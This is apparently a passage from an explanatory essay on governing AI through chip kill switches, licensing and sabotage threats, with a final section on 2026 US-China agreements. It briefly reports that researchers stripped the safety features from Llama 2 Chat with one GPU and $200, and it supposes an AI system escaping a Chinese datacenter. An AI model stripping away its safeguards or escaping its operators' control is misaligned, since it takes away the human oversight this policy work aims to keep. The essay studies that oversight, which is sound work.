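In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a way to restrain rivals without a treaty or special chips. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, they argue, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps first with covert cyberattacks and then, if those failed, by bombing the datacenters. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and expect the threat to deter such bids. Aarne and Petrie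 describe their mutual veto as a less explosive version of the same idea, "both literally and figuratively".

Sabotage can disable chips that have no lock, without their owner's consent. But the attackers have to find the right datacenter and judge how close the project is to success, perhaps from poor intelligence. They also risk the victim treating the attack as an act of war. By contrast, refusing a license damages nothing, and the government can reverse the refusal the next day.

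A licensing treaty would not eliminate the threat of sabotage. If a government discovered that a rival had unlocked its chips, refusing licenses would no longer stop them, and an attack might be one of the few options left.

### What a switch can't reach

A switch can disable only the chips that have one. Under Aarne and Petrie's plan, governments would register and monitor AI chips that lack locks, but would probably exempt consumer graphics cards. Aarne and Petrie accept that some people would still get small amounts of unregistered computing power.

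Turning off a cluster doesn't delete copies of the models trained on it, and changing a copy can be cheap. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety features from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. Some specialized models take little computing even to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than human experts, needed fewer than 10<sup>23</sup> operations, less than a hundredth of the pause button's initial limit.

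If the limit applies to each chip or license, developers can also split a large training run into smaller ones that each stay within it. They can spread a run over several sites too, which is becoming easier. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites work at DeepMind that trained models across distributed machines with about one-hundredth of the network capacity previously required, for comparable performance. A developer might also improve an existing model and never do a run large enough to need approval.

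Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 16,500 chips a week to train would, two years later, take:

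16,500 ÷ 6<sup>2</sup> ≈ 460 chips

These would draw about 600 kilowatts, which would be hard to pick out among ordinary commercial buildings.

Chips still matter. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Sastry and colleagues expect that the most capable models will keep needing the most computing, even as it becomes cheap to match older ones. A switch on large clusters could therefore slow the leading developers, but it would be much worse at stopping a known dangerous ability from spreading.

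### The case against the nuclear comparison

Critics of compute governance also object to treating AI chips like weapons, because locking them may stop useful work. Sastry and colleagues, who favor governing compute, take this objection seriously. They cite the policy analyst Adam Thierer, who credits much of the growth of digital technology to people usually not needing permission to compute. They also worry that a government could use central control over computing to suppress dissent, or that powerful companies could use it against their competitors.

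Their main answer is that the controls can be narrow. They estimate that datacenter AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips in 2022, so even strict rules would leave almost all computing unaffected. This is less reassuring now that so many people depend on the services those few chips provide.

The nuclear treaties are also a poor precedent for a switch, because the IAEA's inspectors can only report what they find and cannot shut down a reactor remotely. The pause-button report presents the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which 191 states have joined, as proof that countries can govern a dangerous technology together. Inspectors did uncover Iran's undeclared enrichment facilities, but the treaty did not stop North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 and went on to build nuclear weapons.

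The treaty also let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them. An AI switch would have to restrain the United States and China, the countries with the most to lose from it. The nuclear record is therefore a reasonable argument for inspecting datacenters, but it gives almost no reason to think the strongest states would let a rival turn theirs off.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

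The two governments had not agreed to anything like that by December 2026. When Xi Jinping visited the White House on September 24, he urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while President Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *Under human control* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they did agree to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House said they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

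Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On November 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

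The incident channel is the most useful of these steps for stopping a dangerous AI system. Like the 1971 accidents agreement, it gives each government a way to warn the other when something has gone wrong. If an AI system escaped from a Chinese datacenter, American officials could use the channel to ask Beijing to shut the datacenter down, and Beijing could give the order itself. Neither country would need a key to the other's chips, but the Americans would still want to confirm the shutdown by seeing the datacenter's power use fall.
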